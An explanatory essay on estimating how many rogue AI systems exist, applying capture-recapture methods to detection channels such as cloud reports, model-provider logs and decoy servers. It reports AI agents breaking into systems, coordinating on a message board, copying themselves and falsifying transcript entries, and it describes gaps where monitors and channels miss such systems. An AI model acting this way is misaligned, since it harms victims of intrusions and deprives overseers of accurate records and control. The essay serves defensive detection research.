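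An investigator has to decide what counts as one AI system before comparing two lists of them. The agents that METR studied were about 1,200 runs, about 95% of them instances of one OpenAI research model and the rest of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. They communicated mostly through a single message board. The incident therefore involved about 1,200 systems, two systems or one, depending on whether the unit is a running instance, a model or a coordinated group. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher quoted in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, suggests that it may be better to view such a swarm as a single mind.

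The right unit to count depends on the question. A cloud company that wants to clear rogue systems off its machines needs to count running instances. A government that wants to prevent a population from returning also needs to count stored copies of the weights, since an idle copy can be started again later and one copy can serve many instances. Someone who wants to know how many separate plans are under way needs to count groups.

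Even a running instance can be hard to define. In METR's account, one agent passed its notes to a second agent, which continued the same task with a larger budget. Technical resets sometimes returned an agent's memory to an earlier state while its messages stayed on the board. An analyst would need a rule for whether to count the successor and the reset agent as new members of the population.

Matching agents by what they call themselves is unreliable. METR's investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, outside researchers describe about 18,000 posts by agents on public websites, under more than 3,700 self-chosen names. The number of agents could be lower if some used several names, or higher if some shared one. Agents in the Tencent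 fleet sometimes identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, though Eicher and colleagues think they were probably mistaken. Skynet causes another difficulty. It spreads by giving its instructions to whatever model it has taken over, so a count of weights would mostly count its victims' models.

Copying can cause undercounting because a copy may inherit the feature used to identify the original. Biologists do not have this problem with banded ducks, whose offspring hatch without bands. Suppose that 600 instances are running and one channel records 120 of them. Every instance then makes one copy, and a second channel finds 160 of the 1,200 now running. On average, 16 of the 160 are instances that the first channel recorded, and another 16 are copies of such instances. If analysts can tell copies from originals, they estimate 120 × 160 / 16 = 1,200, the correct number for the later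 date. If they match systems by something that copies inherit, such as the weights, they count 32 matches and estimate 600, which is the number of original instances and half the number now running.

### What each channel would find

Five channels could plausibly contribute lists. Some would see much the same systems, while others would see almost entirely different ones.

| Detection channel | Systems it could record | Systems it would tend to miss | Most similar channel |
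|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-provider reports | Those on rented or hijacked cloud machines | Those on home devices or private hardware | Payment tracing |
| Model-provider logs | Those using a model that the company hosts | Those running their own copy of the weights | Cloud-provider reports, if one company sells both services |
| Decoy servers | Those searching for exposed machines | Those that pay for what they use | Victims' reports |
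| Payment tracing | Those buying computing power | Those hijacking it | Cloud-provider reports |
| Victims' reports | Those doing noticeable damage | Those that harm nobody, or that look like human attackers | Decoy servers |

Cloud reports and payment tracing both begin with customers' accounts, so they would find many of the same systems and the estimate would be too low. Anthropic suggests that medium-sized models could gather computing power by hijacking cheap internet-connected devices, and both channels would miss systems that did so. Payment tracing and decoy servers would find few of the same systems, because a system that can buy computing power has less need to break into a server. The estimate would then be too high, as with specialised blocklists.

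Model-provider logs have the best published evidence of any detection channel. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 records of its own security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The search found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, but it left out a set of relevant records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, of which an automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

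Finding all four again is encouraging but weak evidence that the list is complete. The same company searched its own files each time, and by the last search it knew what such an incident looked like. The scan also covers only what happened on Anthropic's side. The count also depends on the unit used. One of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so the scan found either four incidents or seven runs.

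OpenAI's disclosure did not tell Anthropic about any particular Claude instance, so it could not create a false match between two lists. But it did prompt Anthropic to search for the same kind of event, break-ins during security tests. If every company reacts to the latest disclosure this way, their lists will cover that kind of event well and may all neglect others.

METR's investigation includes a rare check of one record of AI agents against another. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later took about 300 messages about the attack from the message board and checked which came from agents in those transcripts. It could trace 25% of the messages, and METR thinks the true share was probably slightly higher. If the transcripts also covered 25% of the attacking agents, there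 could have been up to 285 / 0.25 = 1,140 attackers, compared with the roughly 700 that METR counted later. However, the share of agents covered could differ from the share of messages traced if some agents wrote many more messages than others, and some of the 285 agents may not have joined the attack.

OpenAI then provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. METR sampled 100 messages from the board and concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the activity there. However, OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for the board's name, so the check could reveal missing users of the board but not agents that had communicated only elsewhere. METR also found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it noticed were small tests, but a list that its own members can alter is less reliable than a researcher's records of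 trapped animals.

The posts on public websites were discovered through a different channel. The collusion.wiki researchers worked from edit histories and internet addresses, without access to OpenAI's records. They believe the agents that wrote the posts were OpenAI's but distinct from the group that attacked Hugging Face. Almost all the posts date from before 23 June, and the experiment behind the attack began in July. An analyst who treated the two groups as samples of one population would find few or no matches and might estimate an enormous number of agents. So little overlap more likely means that the groups came from separate experiments.

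Decoy servers collect plenty of data, but little of it can be used to count attackers. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of IP addresses, and TechRadar notes that the company does not say how many attackers were behind them. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* proposes decoys that would appeal to a rogue system but be of little use to ordinary customers, and recommends setting them up early to learn how much activity they attract when few or no rogue systems exist. It also acknowledges that a very capable system might recognise the decoys or have no need of them. The decoys would then mostly record less capable systems, and the estimate would miss the most capable ones, which matter most.

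Victims' reports are rarely independent of the other channels, because victims ask for help. When Hugging Face discovered the agents, they were using a Modal customer's machine, so Hugging Face contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have them locked out. If Modal had been compiling a list of such incidents, this one would have appeared on both Modal's list and the list of victims' reports because Hugging Face had reported it.

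### Two channels and an estimate of 600

Suppose 600 instances are running and two channels look for them independently. The first finds 120 and the second 80, with 16 in common, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 120 × 80 / 16 = 600. With only 16 matches, the chance error is about ±50% even if every assumption holds. The table shows what happens when one assumption fails.

| What happens | First channel | Second channel | Both | Estimate | True number |
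|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The channels are independent | 120 | 80 | 16 | 600 | 600 |
| The first tells the second about 24 instances it had missed | 120 | 104 | 40 | 312 | 600 |
| 90 of the first 120 are shut down before the second looks | 120 | 68 | 4 | 2,040 | 600, then 510 |
| Another 600 instances are invisible to both channels | 120 | 80 | 16 | 600 | 1,200 |

The 24 tips in the second row act like police referrals to drug treatment, and the estimate falls by almost half.

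In the third row, 510 instances remain, including 30 that the first channel recorded. The second channel still finds about 13% of the running instances, or 68, and four of these are among the 30. Shutting down 90 instances has more than tripled the estimate, even though the population is now smaller. Lists that record people as they leave a population have the same effect. The estimate is also very unstable, since a fifth match would lower it to 1,632.

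The last row has the same counts as the first. Tips and shutdowns together can also produce these counts. If the first channel passes 12 of the other 26 surviving instances on its list to the second, the second channel's list grows from 68 to 80 and the overlap from 4 to 16. An investigator with counts of 120, 80 and 16 therefore cannot tell an undisturbed population of 600 from one that has lost 90 members, or from one twice as large.

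When instances are found in groups, the chance error is larger than it appears. Suppose that the 600 instances form 60 groups of ten, and that finding one member reveals the other nine. The first channel finds 12 groups and the second finds eight. On average they share 1.6 groups, or 16 instances, as before, but the actual number of shared groups must be whole. One shared group gives an estimate of 960, and two give 480. About 15% of the time the channels share no groups, and there is no estimate. An analyst who treats every instance as a separate find would publish an interval that is much too narrow.

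### Keeping the channels apart

If both channels search during the same week and nobody shuts anything down until the week is over, the estimate falls from 2,040 back to 600. However, harmful systems keep running for several more days. Few companies would accept this for a system that was attacking a hospital, and those that made exceptions for the most dangerous systems would shut down the ones that are easiest to notice.

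A channel that keeps dated logs can act on a detection at once and still search later for everything that was active in a given week, including systems that no longer exist. The outside researchers could count posts and names this way long after the agents had stopped, because the websites kept old versions of their pages. According to collusion.wiki, visitors from OpenAI's addresses began viewing those pages on 21 June, and the agents' regular posting ended the next day. A channel limited to live activity would have found almost nothing a week later. Some deleted pages are lost, however, because the sites did not save very short edits.

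Channels could also delay sharing their finds, or at least record which ones came from a tip. In the worked example, removing the 24 tips restores the second channel's count to 80 and the overlap to 16, because that channel had already finished its own search. If tips arrive before the search, the analyst should delete them from both lists, estimate the rest, and add them back. Suppose that the first channel passes on 30 of its 120 finds, chosen at random, and that the second would have found four of these anyway. Deleting the 30 from both lists leaves 90 finds on the first and 76 on the second, with 12 in common. The estimate is then 90 × 76 / 12 = 570, and adding the 30 back gives 600. Deleting them from the second list alone would give 120 × 76 / 12 = 760. This method assumes that the tips are representative of the first channel's finds. If they are mainly ones that the second channel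 was likely to find, the remaining overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

Companies may refuse to show each other their lists. Zander and colleagues used encryption to compare private lists of IP addresses, but this would seldom help here because a cloud company's account number can't be matched to a victim's description of an attack.

The removal method needs only one channel because it estimates the population from the fall in the catch between rounds. A channel with a 20% chance of detecting each instance would find 120 of the 600 in the first round. After those were shut down, it would find 96 of the remaining 480, which gives an estimate of 120² / (120 − 96) = 600. But rogue systems can replace their losses by copying themselves. If the survivors increase by 10% between rounds, the second catch is about 106 and the estimate rises to just over 1,000. If they increase by 25%,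 the second catch is also 120 and the method gives no estimate. The rounds would therefore need to be close enough together that the systems had little time to copy themselves.

### Test agents that the searchers do not know about

None of these remedies helps with the 600 invisible instances. Organisers could release authorised test agents, whose number and location they know, and see how many each channel finds. The searchers should not know which agents are tests, and analysts would have to remove the test agents from the lists afterwards.

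Suppose the organisers release 50 test agents and the first channel finds ten. Its detection rate is then about 20%, and its 120 genuine finds imply a population of 120 / 0.20 = 600. The method needs no second channel, so there is no overlap for tips and shutdowns to distort. But it needs many test agents, because ten finds out of 50 are compatible with a detection rate from about 11% to 33%, and so with a population of roughly 360 to 1,070.

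The larger uncertainty is whether the test agents resemble real rogue systems. If rogue systems are only half as easy to find as the test agents, the same 120 finds imply 1,200 of them. Designers will tend to base test agents on rogue systems that have already been found. The test agents can't show that detection channels miss a particular kind of system unless someone thought to include that kind.

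Safety rules would also make the test agents less realistic. The agents could run only on machines whose owners had agreed, and they should not copy themselves freely or harm anyone, so organisers could not use them to test whether real victims report attacks. Even careful organisers can lose track of what a test agent can reach. All four of the incidents that Anthropic investigated began in tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions there was no connection.

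A safer alternative is to run detection systems on records of past incidents, as Anthropic did with its three main cases. Its newest blocking systems caught the behaviour reliably, and an older one would have blocked two of the three incidents. A new monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed one of them. Three incidents are far too few to establish a detection rate. All three had also already been noticed, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors would detect unknown incidents.

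### When every channel finds nothing

At present the practical question is what it means if nobody finds a rogue system. Suppose that one system has survived outside human control, and that each of three independent channels has a 60% chance of finding it. All three miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Now suppose that one survivor in ten is of a kind that no channel can see, while the others are as easy to find as before. The probability of finding nothing is then

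0.1 + 0.9 × 0.064 ≈ 0.158,

or about 16%. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the invisible kind, and improving the three channels would not reduce it.

Systems can also escape notice without being completely invisible. If half of survivors have a 90% chance of being found by each channel and the other half have only a 30% chance, each channel still finds 60% on average. The chance that all three channels miss a survivor is 17%, because they tend to miss the same ones.

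What someone should conclude from a result of zero also depends on their earlier estimate. If they put the chance of a survivor at 20%, they should lower it to about 2%, assuming the three channels are independent and no systems are invisible. If one survivor in ten is invisible, they should lower it to about 4%. Both reductions are large, but they depend on the 60% detection rate, which nobody has measured for any real channel.

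If survivors were visible or invisible independently of each other, a second survivor would reduce the chance of finding nothing from 16% to about 2.5%. But copies of one system are likely to behave alike. If one is invisible to every channel, the others probably are too, so the chance of finding nothing stays at 10% or more however many survivors there are.

In the scenario of 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026, if each instance independently had even a one in a thousand chance of being found, we would expect about 100 finds and would almost certainly see at least one. The lack of any confirmed find by mid-October is therefore good evidence against a large and varied population. It is much weaker evidence against a handful of systems, or against many copies that all escape detection for the same reason.

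Test agents could be used to measure the chance of escaping every channel directly. If three channels each find 60% of 50 test agents, independence predicts that about three agents will escape all of them. If eight escape, the channels share a blind spot. Even if the channels together find all 50, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 6% because the sample is small.

Relying on a result of zero also means assuming that someone would recognise a rogue system and make the find public. The agents on the public websites began posting on 24 May, under names such as "OpenAIResearcher". OpenAI's and METR's reports on the Hugging Face incident, published three months later, do not explicitly mention the main website the agents used, according to collusion.wiki, although people at OpenAI had apparently been viewing it since June.
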